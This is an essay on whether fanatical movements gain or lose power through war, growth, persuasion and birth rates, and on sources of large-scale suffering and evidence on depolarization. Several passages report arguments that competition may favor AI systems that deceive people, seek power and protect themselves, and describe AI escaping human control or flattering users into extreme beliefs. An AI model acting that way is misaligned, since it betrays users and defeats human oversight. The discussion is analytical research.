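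The Soviet Union's experience suggests that devotion may help a movement in war while dogma hurts it. When German troops advanced on Moscow in 1941, Stalin appealed to people's love of the motherland rather than to communism. He also stopped political commissars from overruling commanders and ended the campaign against the Orthodox Church. As the war turned in his favor, he brought the commissars back.

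Fanatics seem better at taking over a country than at beating other countries. Lenin, Mao and Iran's revolutionaries all took power by force, and Hitler tried to before gaining it through elections and intimidation. Althaus and colleagues argue that people who are certain of their cause are more willing to attempt a coup and more ruthless in carrying it out. Once in power, such rulers are hard to remove. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it took foreign armies to bring down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

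Fanatical governments can also put a larger share of their resources into weapons. North Korea probably spends about 25 percent of its output on its military and nuclear program, while many European countries have often spent less than 2 percent. But North Korea's economy is only about $30 billion, so this comes to about $7.5 billion a year, which the United States could match with less than 0.03 percent of its output. North Korea gets more protection from its threats than from its spending, and those threats are believable partly because its rulers seem willing to do terrible things.

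The same qualities create enemies. Communists, religious fundamentalists and rival nationalists usually hate one another and moderates. Some do cooperate, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor united Americans who had wanted to stay out of the war. ISIS wasted resources defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy said the final battle would be there. War therefore seems to favor fanatics when a state is collapsing and many factions are competing for it, and to work against them when they provoke a coalition of stronger states.

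### Economic and scientific growth

Fanaticism looks much worse for growth. People who treat doubt as evil have trouble noticing mistakes, and officials who fear punishment have little reason to report them. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to one of the deadliest famines in history. Germany's wartime nuclear program failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". They also drove out many of the scientists who went on to help their enemies.

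Korea comes close to a natural experiment. It was divided in the 1940s, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times as wealthy as North Koreans. If the two sides began about equally rich, the North's relative wealth per person shrank at a rate equivalent to an s of about −1 per 25-year generation. This is far larger in magnitude than the values of s discussed so far, though the comparison can't separate the effect of fanaticism from the effects of central planning, sanctions and tyranny.

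Yet North Korea's rulers still control about 26 million people. Their country has lost almost all of its relative economic weight, but they have kept power at home by preventing people from leaving and having weapons that deter invasion. Slow growth eliminates fanatical movements only if it eventually makes them lose territory, followers or control. For suffering risks, a regime that falls far behind economically but keeps its prisoners may be nearly as bad as one that keeps up.

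Fanatics can also avoid some of the disadvantages of dogma. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket by letting engineers think freely about engineering. Regimes can also steal technology they can't invent, and stolen AI models would be especially valuable. Some rulers give up fanaticism instead. China's government abandoned Mao's policies for a pragmatic approach and became the world's second-largest economy while remaining authoritarian. Economic competition can thus reduce fanaticism without a change of regime.

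A possible advantage is patience. Autocrats don't face elections and can impose hardship for decades to pursue a distant goal, as North Korea did to get nuclear weapons. But Hitler and Mao were often impatient, and patience is of little use to a ruler with a bad plan. The evidence that s is negative is stronger for growth than for the other contests, although much of it comes from a few infamous regimes.

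### Persuasion

Fanatical ideas can spread very quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. At their peak, communist states contained over a third of the world's population, but much of their control depended on armies and secret police, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people communism persuaded.

Other movements have collapsed as sharply. The Ku Klux Klan had 3 to 5 million members in the 1920s and has perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 today. That is roughly a thousandfold decline in a century, or an s of about −1.7 per generation, even before adjusting for US population growth. But people can leave the Klan without giving up its beliefs.

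Tolerant societies have an advantage because most people would rather live in them. For example, more than 70 percent of Chinese students who earn doctorates in science and engineering in the United States stay there after graduating. Liberalism began with a handful of philosophers, and 250 years later most governments at least claim to honor it. But its appeal doesn't help much when a government controls what people hear. In Russia, where state propaganda glorifies the nation's past, approval of Stalin's historical role rose from 28 percent in 2012 to 63 percent in 2023. This corresponds to a cumulative selection of about 1.5 in 11 years, although approving of Stalin doesn't make someone a fanatic.

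Committed fanatics are also hard to win back, so in the model's terms, few of their "successors" switch. Researchers studied jihadists, gang members and other inmates in 35 Spanish prisons. According to Atran, the gang members' attachment to their groups weakened over an average of almost five years in prison, while the jihadists' did not. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* reports that the jihadists were also more willing than other inmates to make sacrifices for their religion.

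A movement's former supporters can keep its values even after it is defeated and discredited. Atran's group interviewed Sunni Arabs in camps for displaced people after ISIS lost Mosul. Most had welcomed ISIS at first but came to see it as brutal, corrupt and hypocritical. They still wanted strict Islamic law and a caliphate, and they rejected democracy as rule by the Shia majority.

Competition through persuasion is therefore very unstable. Fanatics do well when institutions fail and people look for certainty, and badly when life is peaceful and people can compare societies for themselves. A short surge in fanaticism can outweigh a long decline. If fanaticism declined with an s of −0.05, it would take 42 generations to undo the Communists' and Nazis' combined gains in the last years of Weimar Germany.

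### Birth rates

Children often inherit their parents' religion and politics, so groups with large families have an advantage even if they persuade no outsiders. Althaus and colleagues cite the political scientist Eric Kaufmann, who found in 2010 that religious people, and fundamentalists especially, tend to have more children than secular people. They add that the gap is widening, because birth rates are falling particularly fast among secular, educated and liberal people. Some fanatical governments have encouraged births directly, as the Nazis did with their Lebensborn program.

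How much this matters depends on how many children stay in their parents' movement. Suppose a strict religious movement makes up 10 percent of a population, and its couples have four children each while everyone else has two. If all the children stay, the movement grows to 64 percent in four generations, or about a century. If a quarter leave, it reaches 28 percent. If half leave, it falls to 7 percent, because the movement stays the same size while those who leave add to the rest of the population.

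These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a high birth rate alone doesn't settle the matter. Groups that keep their children in the group by isolating them may also limit their influence. The Amish have large families and live by strict rules, but they are pacifists and don't seek political power. Fertility favors traditional religion more clearly than it favors fanaticism, and only some religious traditionalists hate outsiders or support violence.

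Fertility probably gives fanatics a positive s, but the effect is slow. It could change elections and armies over a century. It would matter much less if machines did most of the work and fighting within a few decades, since a large population would then bring little power.

### Whether competition breeds cooperation

AI systems might eventually compete with one another, as human movements do. In his talk, Beren Millidge extends his argument about the origins of kindness to these systems, suggesting that they might evolve something like human decency because affection, anger at cheats and a sense of duty help hold groups together. Liberalism also helped hold societies together by letting people with different beliefs cooperate, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

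Millidge doesn't expect this to happen everywhere. He lists six conditions, and AI could strengthen some of them and destroy others.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system could become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from working together | Both sides have a reason to make deals | Systems with one narrow goal each might have little to trade |
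| Cheating is possible but punishable | Much of morality exists to stop cheats | Systems that read each other's minds might no longer need that morality |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat pays for it later | Better memories would make cheating costlier |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | Systems could share their thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow simple rules, such as not stealing | Systems could calculate exactly when stealing pays |

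Fanatics make the second condition harder to meet. Two AI systems that want different things can usually divide resources, but if one serves people who want their enemies to suffer, its goals directly oppose the enemies' goals. The two sides may still be able to make a deal, since both would lose from a war, but they have less to gain from one than ordinary rivals do.

The last row of the table raises a deeper problem. One critic who commented on the transcript distinguishes caring about friends for their own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People drop a merely useful habit when it stops working, as they might switch to a better appointment calendar. An AI that cooperates only because it is useful could likewise turn on its partners once it no longer benefits. Human friendship lasts better because evolution made people value it directly, and competition among AI systems would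 not necessarily do the same.

Another objection is that cooperation may not include outsiders. Humans cooperate with each other on a huge scale but treat other animals terribly. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, altruism toward the group spread only together with hostility toward other groups, which gives this worry some support. The liberal societies that Millidge praises were often tolerant at home while running colonies and slave plantations abroad. Competition may well breed cooperation, but the donor can't infer from this who will benefit. For suffering risks, the treatment of those too weak to join a coalition may matter most.

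Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that competition may favor AI systems that deceive people, gain power and protect themselves over more scrupulous ones. Natural selection needs only variation, some form of inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because companies and armies will keep copying and modifying whichever systems serve them best. Altruism evolved among relatives and among animals that could repay favors, but AI systems won't be related to humans and may not need anything from them.

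Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this kind of selection looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and often choose docile ones. Developers and customers could likewise favor obedient AI, even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced on their own could become very dangerous.

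The dispute depends on who or what selects the AI systems. The cooperation Millidge describes could emerge even among AI systems evolving without human control, if they were about equally strong, whereas the docility Boudry and Friederich describe requires people to stay in charge. Docile AI would serve whatever values its owner holds, so a fanatic could also breed obedient systems and make his values more influential. If Boudry and Friederich are right, the donor has more reason to care about the values of the people doing the breeding.

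### If AI does the fighting, research and persuading

AI soldiers wouldn't need promises of paradise, and their commanders could inspect them for disloyalty instead of testing them with harsh rules. This would remove much of the advantage Walter describes, because moderate leaders could have equally reliable troops. But it would also remove some of fanatics' weaknesses, since they would no longer need many followers, broad coalitions or talented people who might emigrate. Millidge notes that empires have stayed limited in size partly because rulers have to worry that the generals they send out will want the throne. A ruler who could send out copies of one loyal AI would not have this worry.

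Having fewer moral limits might give fanatics a larger advantage than before. Althaus and colleagues observe that cruel experiments on prisoners never gave fanatical regimes a large advantage, but they think such regimes might benefit from exploiting digital minds in ways that cause extreme suffering. Threats could also remain effective. On the other hand, AI might let someone carry out a coup through manipulation, with little bloodshed, so ordinary ambitious people could attempt one too.

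Research would probably become the most important contest, because better AI would help its owner win the others. This should hurt fanatics if they insist that their AI agree with them, since a rival's more truthful AI would make better discoveries. But an AI could repeat the official ideology to its rulers while reasoning honestly about physics, much as Soviet weapons scientists did. Fanatics could also steal a model that they were unable to invent. The leading AI companies are in the United States, and Althaus and colleagues think the most fanatical regimes have almost no chance of catching up. They are less sure that the United States will remain a liberal democracy.

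Persuasion would matter most while human opinion still decides who controls AI. AI systems that flatter their users could reinforce extreme beliefs, or offer each person a version of an ideology tailored to them. AI systems could also help people check claims and understand their opponents. The net effect is unknown. Rapid economic upheaval could also give fanatics an opening like the one they had in Weimar Germany.

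Althaus and colleagues think that fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world, though they also take seriously a future in which fanatics permanently keep a small share of power. That seems a reasonable reading of the economic evidence, but the other contests make it hard to be confident, and AI could change all of them. A small error in s would reverse the forecast. If fanatics start with 10 percent of power and AI systems go through 120 generations in a decade, the fanatics would end up with about 55 percent at an s of 0.02 and about 1 percent at an s of −0.02. No existing evidence measures s nearly that precisely.

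## Which suffering comes from competition and which from hatred

Even if the donor knew whether fanatics would gain or lose power, the donor would still need to consider how much suffering fanatics would cause and how much would happen without them. Vast suffering could come from people who want to punish their enemies, but also from threats between rivals, from work that hurts the minds doing it, and from races for territory. Moderating fanaticism and limiting competition affect these dangers differently, and ending competition could make one of them worse.

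### Mass killings since 1800

Much of the historical case for worrying about hatred rests on a list of mass killings that Althaus and colleagues compiled. They count 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 68 percent of these deaths. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten, including the killings under Stalin and Mao and the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war fought by a self-proclaimed messiah's followers in 19th-century China. They attribute the other two, World War I and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo, mainly to great-power competition and greed.

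For events with more than 500,000 deaths, they also classified the killers' motives and type of government. Fanatics caused 174 million of these 253 million deaths, or 69 percent. People with other motives caused 16 percent, which leaves about 15 percent in neither category. Democracies caused less than 3 percent.

The researchers tried to count only intentional killing. They included the famine in Ukraine that Stalin deliberately made worse, but not the roughly 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward or the 25 to 30 million in famines in British India, which they consider unintended. For three older cases with poor records, including the Taiping Rebellion, they also counted deaths from hunger and disease. They say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of their classifications.

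Counting differently would lower the fanatics' share, but probably not below half. Adding the Indian and Chinese famines lowers it to about 66 percent if Mao's famine counts as the work of fanatics, and 56 percent if it doesn't. The count also omits the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people. Most of those deaths came before 1800, so including them would mean adding other early atrocities too.

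Another objection is that the count is too lenient toward states that saw themselves as liberal. An Indonesian sociologist points to the anti-communist massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed 500,000 to 1 million Indonesians with Western encouragement. Deaths on this scale would barely change the totals, but the question of what caused them remains. The defense is that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings and that liberal principles condemn them. Communists can make a similar argument about Stalin, although liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press that can expose such crimes.

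Including animals would greatly change the comparison. If the death of a farm animal mattered 1 percent as much as a human death, one year of slaughtering 70 billion land animals would matter almost three times as much as all 253 million human deaths. Farmers don't slaughter animals out of hatred. Althaus and colleagues call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, but leave it out of their analysis for methodological and practical reasons.

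They focus on intentional deaths because these reveal people's *terminal values*, or what they want for its own sake. Technology has already made deaths from hunger and infection much rarer, and a sufficiently advanced civilization could prevent almost any harm it didn't want. Most of the remaining harm would then be intentional. The law treats murder as worse than manslaughter for a similar reason, since intent better predicts what a person will do next.

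This is a good reason to leave out accidental famines, but a weaker reason to leave out factory farming. Technology made it possible to raise billions of animals indoors, and most people with the power to stop it have preferred cheap meat. The argument also assumes that powerful agents will be free to act on their values. If competition continues, they may have to do whatever keeps them in power. Althaus and colleagues themselves expect evolutionary and economic forces to shape most of what powerful agents want.

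The 69 percent figure also doesn't separate hatred from competition, because power struggles played a part in essentially all of these atrocities. If a massacre required both a fanatical leader and a war, removing either would have prevented it. The share of deaths preventable by moderating fanaticism and the share preventable by limiting competition may therefore add up to well over 100 percent.

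### Punishment for its own sake

Most people think wrongdoers deserve some punishment even if it deters nobody, but they usually want it limited and reserved for serious crimes. Althaus and colleagues worry that fanatics with advanced AI could punish enormous numbers of people forever. To find out how many people might want this, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

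The analysis included only the 1,084 participants who passed two attention checks, gave a valid age and said they had answered honestly. It also excluded people whose answers clearly contradicted each other, such as anyone who thought that 80 percent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60 percent deserved unbearable pain forever.

Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that there should be a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

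Since people may agree with a dramatic statement without thinking about it, the researchers looked for answers that were "consistent and concerning". To qualify, participants had to agree with a statement and choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain. They also had to say, when asked separately, that at least 1 percent of humanity (more than 80 million people) deserved this fate.

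| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. China, which the researchers describe as mostly atheist or agnostic, is in the higher group, while mostly Muslim Pakistan is in the lower one.

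The Pakistani figures are especially unreliable, however, because only 13 percent of the people sampled there met the inclusion criteria. Of these, 51 percent agreed with creating hell, 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent also thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Participants could earn more per hour by answering quickly, so some who agreed may have considered only whether they disliked evil people. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent. The samples weren't representative, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions.

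Even sincere answers to a hypothetical question may be poor evidence of what people would do. Althaus and colleagues reply that AI could make doing something almost as easy as saying it, since a person might only have to tell a powerful system what they want. They compare this to the bombing of Hiroshima, carried out by a crew who probably couldn't have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

The survey gives only modest support to moderating fanaticism as a remedy. Agreement with creating hell correlated at 0.26 to 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism, such as the belief that some texts or people are always right. Even at 0.37, one measure accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in the other. So many people who want eternal punishment may not be especially fanatical in other ways, and a campaign that made voters less hostile to the other party might not change their views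 on punishing evil.

Religious leaders may have more influence over some of these people than voting reformers do. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and expect that most would consider it blasphemous. But they fear that a fanatic might try to build one anyway to make scripture come true, or that a flattering AI might build one to confirm its user's beliefs.

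Limiting competition between states could reduce suffering or increase it. Wars leave people humiliated and resentful, so fewer wars should mean less desire for revenge. But punishment takes resources that a regime could otherwise use to grow, so regimes with strong rivals have some reason to limit it. A regime without rivals could go on punishing people indefinitely. A treaty between states also wouldn't stop competition inside a movement. During the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, people tried to prove their loyalty by being more extreme than one another. When people compete this way, anyone who suggests a milder punishment can look like a traitor.

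### Threats that rivals carry out

Someone might also cause suffering to get something else. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Bob would have been better off, by his own values, if Alice had never existed, yet she may hate neither him nor the animals.

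Compassion makes people easier to threaten. A ruler who cares only about his own territory can concentrate on defending it, but someone who cares about all suffering has a reason to give in to anyone who can create new victims. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

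A small number of executed threats could outweigh a great deal of good, because creating suffering may take far fewer resources than creating enough good to make up for it. Suppose 99 percent of all resources support good lives and 1 percent go to carrying out threats. If each unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm slightly exceeds all the good combined. A donor who cares only about reducing suffering would be worried about the threats however much good there was.

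A threat leads to the worst outcome only when its target refuses to give in and the other side follows through, and fanaticism can make both more likely. Fanatics' threats are easier to believe, and therefore more tempting to make. Fanatics are also less likely to give in, because they see concessions as betrayal. In 1945, Japan's government fought on after losing its navy and air force, and even after an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. It surrendered only after a second bomb. But the United States, a democracy, dropped both bombs, so moderate governments can also carry out terrible threats.

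Moderation should therefore reduce the danger, but a tolerant, selfish power could still profit from extortion. If moderation also led people to care more about animals or artificial minds, extortionists would have more to threaten.

Limiting competition helps only if the limits cover threats. Under faithful succession, selection has ended, but the powers can still threaten one another. A law against threats might solve this, though Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept it or that it would last. There is little public research on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

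### Minds that suffer because it is efficient

Competition causes suffering most directly when suffering makes workers more productive. Bostrom describes what might happen if human minds ran as software and multiplied faster than the economy grew. If their number doubled every three days, a thousand workers would become about a million in a month. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall until workers could barely pay for the computers that ran them.

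Bostrom fears that his eudaemonic agents would then lose out, leaving only "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", with workers toiling to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Play might survive as a way to show off abilities, like a peacock's tail, but an auditor could probably check those abilities using fewer resources.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, software minds hire specialists to do more and more of their thinking, starting with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Eventually, no conscious minds may be left. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. But for someone who cares only about preventing suffering, it would be one of the safest outcomes. Fierce competition could therefore produce enormous suffering or none, depending on whether the most productive minds are conscious and whether pain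 helps them work.

Tomasik thinks pain might help artificial minds learn. Animals evolved pain as they began to learn from experience, which let them adapt within a lifetime instead of waiting for evolution. It also helped them make trade-offs, such as putting up with the cold outside a burrow to find food. Developers of artificial minds may want systems that learn from bad outcomes for the same reasons. But a program can learn from a negative score without necessarily feeling anything, and nobody has shown that the fastest learners must suffer.

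Moderation would do little to reduce this kind of suffering, since even tolerant democracies have plenty of factory farms. It might help indirectly, if a more open political culture gave advocates for animals and software a better hearing.

Bargaining may work better against suffering caused by competition than against suffering caused by hatred. Forethought suggests that if it were cheap to improve the welfare of digital minds, the minority who cared about them could pay everyone else to do it. Similarly, someone today could pay a shop to discount alternatives to animal products. The sellers in these trades give up nothing they value, whereas a person who thinks that justice requires eternal torment may refuse any payment to forgo it.

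Strong competition makes such bargains harder because a compassionate minority that has been falling behind will have fewer resources to offer. Competition can also do damage before anyone loses. Bostrom points out that powers expecting to fall behind might give up worthwhile activities in advance. Similarly, a company could stop protecting its AI workers from pain because it fears that a rival is about to stop protecting its own.

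This makes the case for limiting competition stronger than the case for moderating fanaticism, at least if suffering turns out to be efficient. But the limits would have to cover all serious competitors. If only one country banned painful training methods, the others could grow faster and eventually hold most of the power.

### Races that nobody wants

Rivals can also do harm by racing for territory, even if none of them wants anything cruel. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what might happen if settlers spread through space without enforceable property rights. They send out small craft called seeds. A seed that lands at an unclaimed star keeps it, builds up resources there and launches more seeds.

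Suppose each colony launches N seeds and, on average, one in every A survives the journey and founds a new colony. The number of colonies then grows by a factor of N/A per generation. As long as N/A is greater than 1, settlers can accept having fewer descendants in order to move faster, for example by launching earlier or flying farther. Those who do pull ahead and take over the frontier. This continues until N/A falls to 1. By then, if a colony at the leading edge launches a million seeds, on average only one succeeds.

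Almost everyone at the frontier keeps moving, so settlers leave few people and vast unused resources behind. Anyone who wanted to fill space with happy lives would see this as a terrible waste. It is less obviously bad to someone focused on suffering, because burned fuel and empty star systems don't feel anything. The risk of suffering would be much greater if the seeds carried conscious minds. Nearly all of them would die on the way, and the pressure for speed would leave few resources for sparing them pain.

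This kind of selection may not have time to produce much effect. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that Hanson's settlers travel fairly short distances, so selection has many generations to act on. If they instead sent probes straight to every reachable galaxy, and from there to individual stars, they would need only a few generations. T in the odds formula would then be so small that even a fairly large advantage for reckless settlers might not matter much.

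Traveling faster could still mean sending far fewer probes. Sandberg considers an idealized civilization that can turn matter completely into energy. If it sends 65 percent of its available mass as probes and burns the rest to accelerate them, they can travel at 76 percent of the speed of light. To reach 96 percent, it would have to burn 73 percent of the mass and send only 27 percent. If two rivals both chose the higher speed, each would send less than half as many probes and neither would gain a lead.

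Sometimes, though, waiting to build a faster probe is better than launching immediately. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one-billionth of the speed of light arrives about a year earlier, so even this improvement can justify a one-year delay. If the rivals know each other's plans, the richer side can match the poorer side's moves and win. The poorer side might therefore launch early and in secret, or gamble on fast probes that are likely to fail. Openness would make such a race more predictable, but the poorer side would have little reason to agree to it.

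It's unclear whether these races would turn violent. Phil Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue in Nautilus that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, rejects his picture of a war of all against all but agrees that plans for space should take suffering risks into account. In World War I, great-power rivalry killed millions without fanatics in charge, although Althaus and colleagues think fervent nationalism played a part.

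Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or try to disturb them as little as possible will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Persuading some settlers to be more restrained wouldn't be enough, because the others would reach new territory first. Limiting competition is therefore the more direct remedy when all sides would rather slow down, and moderation helps mainly by making an agreement easier to reach. Neither would persuade Carlsmith's locusts, which don't want to slow down.

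### Suffering without competition

Ending all competition wouldn't end suffering. Tomasik points out that people with no rivals might run simulations of evolution. If the simulated animals could feel, this could repeat the misery of Earth's history on an astronomical scale. People might also keep using minds that learn through something like pain, since rapid learning would still be useful.

On the whole, Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, because there would be less pressure to make minds learn as fast as possible, and people could spend less on conflict and gain more from cooperation. If competition pushed everyone back to bare subsistence, he thinks concern for the powerless would probably fade, having been a brief exception in a long history of egoism.

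Without competition, the treatment of the powerless would depend mainly on what the people in charge wanted. A government with no rivals could ban cruel simulations and painful labor without worrying about falling behind. It could also build the hell that between a tenth and a quarter of the survey's participants seemed to want, with no outside power to stop it. The more completely the donor expects competition to end, the more important it is to keep fanatics from being in charge when it does.

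## Moderating political culture: what works and how long it lasts

For moderation to keep fanatics out of power, a campaign must first change how people feel about their opponents. Those people must then choose different leaders or laws, and those leaders or laws must shape the values of whoever holds power much later. Researchers have tested the first step many times, mostly on American voters and over a few weeks. Evidence on the second step is thin and disputed. Nobody has tested the third, and the case for it rests on the arguments about inheritance and lock-in.

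### Short treatments and how fast they fade

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. Through an open call, the researchers collected 252 proposals from academics and campaigners, then chose 25 with the help of an expert panel. They tested these online with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Each person received one short treatment or belonged to a comparison group, then answered questions scored from 0 to 100.

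| Attitude | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction (points) | Effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 | 53% |

The treatment that reduced dislike most was a brewery's advertisement, less than five minutes long, in which pairs of British strangers assemble furniture together, discover that they disagree about politics, and stay to talk over a beer. The average treatment reduced dislike by 5 points, about as much as it had grown over eight years in the United States. When participants could share 50 cents with a stranger from the other party, the average treatment also added 2.2 cents to the 17.6 cents that people gave without treatment.

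The last column of the table comes from a follow-up with 8,644 people, for which the researchers chose ten of the more successful treatments. The reduction in support for violence seems to have lasted best, but the 53 percent that remained of a 2.8-point effect is only 1.5 points. The researchers retested ten effects on support for violence and undemocratic practices, and could still detect just one.

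Other experiments show a similar pattern. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. Three-quarters of the reduction was gone after one week, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025).

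Holliday and colleagues also tested whether more treatment would help. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment later as a "booster shot". Neither approach made the effect much larger or longer-lasting.

Simple arithmetic suggests why boosters might disappoint. Suppose each treatment takes 5.4 points off a person's hostility and a quarter of the effect survives each week. Even if repeated treatments add up perfectly, a weekly program would eventually leave hostility 7.2 points below its starting level just after each treatment and 1.8 points below it just before the next. Ten years of treatment would achieve no more than a month or two, and the benefit would vanish soon after the treatments stopped. These effects lose most of their strength in days, whereas the losses in the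 model of imperfect inheritance were a few percent per generation.

### Conversations with people and chatbots

*The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked with each other about their idea of a perfect day. Hostility dropped by about as much as it had risen in two decades, but the effect was gone within three months. Even right after the conversations, the researchers found no improvement in a broad range of attitudes that help voters hold politicians accountable.

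*Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that sympathy for supporters of the other party rose by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale. The discussions helped less when people disagreed. This is a problem for a donor who wants to moderate fanaticism, because fanatics disagree with other people about almost everything that matters to them.

Chatbots could make such conversations much cheaper. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 American partisans to explain their position on a political issue of their choice. Each then discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and opinion separately, which is hard to do with human partners because someone's party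 usually predicts their views.

Participants became least hostile when a chatbot from the other party agreed with them. The gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other was 5.3 points smaller than among participants whose chatbot agreed with them and belonged to their own party. This comparison may overstate the effect, because chatting with a like-minded ally could itself make people more partisan. Participants were also less satisfied with the conversation, and less willing to have another like it, when the chatbot that agreed with them came from the other party rather than their own.

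At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants took another survey, and the effects on hostility had disappeared. But people who had talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own position. This may matter for fanaticism, which requires devotion to a sacred "us" as well as hatred of "them". However, disagreeing with one's party about tariffs is very different from doubting a sacred cause, and nobody knows whether the effect would last for years.

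### Changing what people see every day

A treatment's effects wouldn't need to last if people received it whenever they opened their phones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested such a treatment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They recruited 1,256 users who agreed to install a browser extension. An AI model checked the political posts in each person's feed for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for violence and opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

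The researchers left everyone's feed alone for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have been trying to please the researchers.

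The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect would fade or whether a year of calmer feeds would do more than a week. Piccardi and colleagues point to large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which found no evidence that showing posts in chronological order changed polarization. Any benefit probably depends on removing hostile posts specifically.

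A platform could keep such a change running without losing much user activity. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people visited X, reposted or liked posts. But they couldn't rule out small losses, which might matter to a company competing for attention. A new owner could also reverse the policy overnight, and a donor who had funded the change would have no control over the platform.

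### Less dislike doesn't mean less violence or fanaticism

Most of these experiments measured dislike of the other party, which matters to the donor only if it leads to something worse. Voelkel and colleagues tested enough treatments to check whether it does. If dislike causes support for violence, the treatments that reduced dislike most should also have reduced support for violence most. The correlation between the two effects was −0.02, while academics who predicted the results had expected 0.46.

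Some treatments improved one outcome and worsened another. In one, participants were told that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of political conflict. This reduced dislike by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices. Another showed scenes of unrest and repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, followed by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3, mainly because of the most conservative Republicans.

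Correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about how much their opponents despised them or wanted to undermine democracy did reduce support for violence a little. So did showing them politicians endorsing democratic principles, such as the two candidates for governor of Utah in their joint 2020 advertisement. A donor worried about violence should therefore prefer these approaches to campaigns that only try to make people like each other.

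Warmer feelings might even be harmful. *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions* links support for extreme actions to similarly positive feelings about both parties. A campaign that warms people toward their opponents without cooling them toward their own side would increase this kind of ambivalence. The near-zero correlation that Voelkel and colleagues found suggests that such campaigns don't generally increase support for violence, but it gives no reason to expect them to reduce it either.

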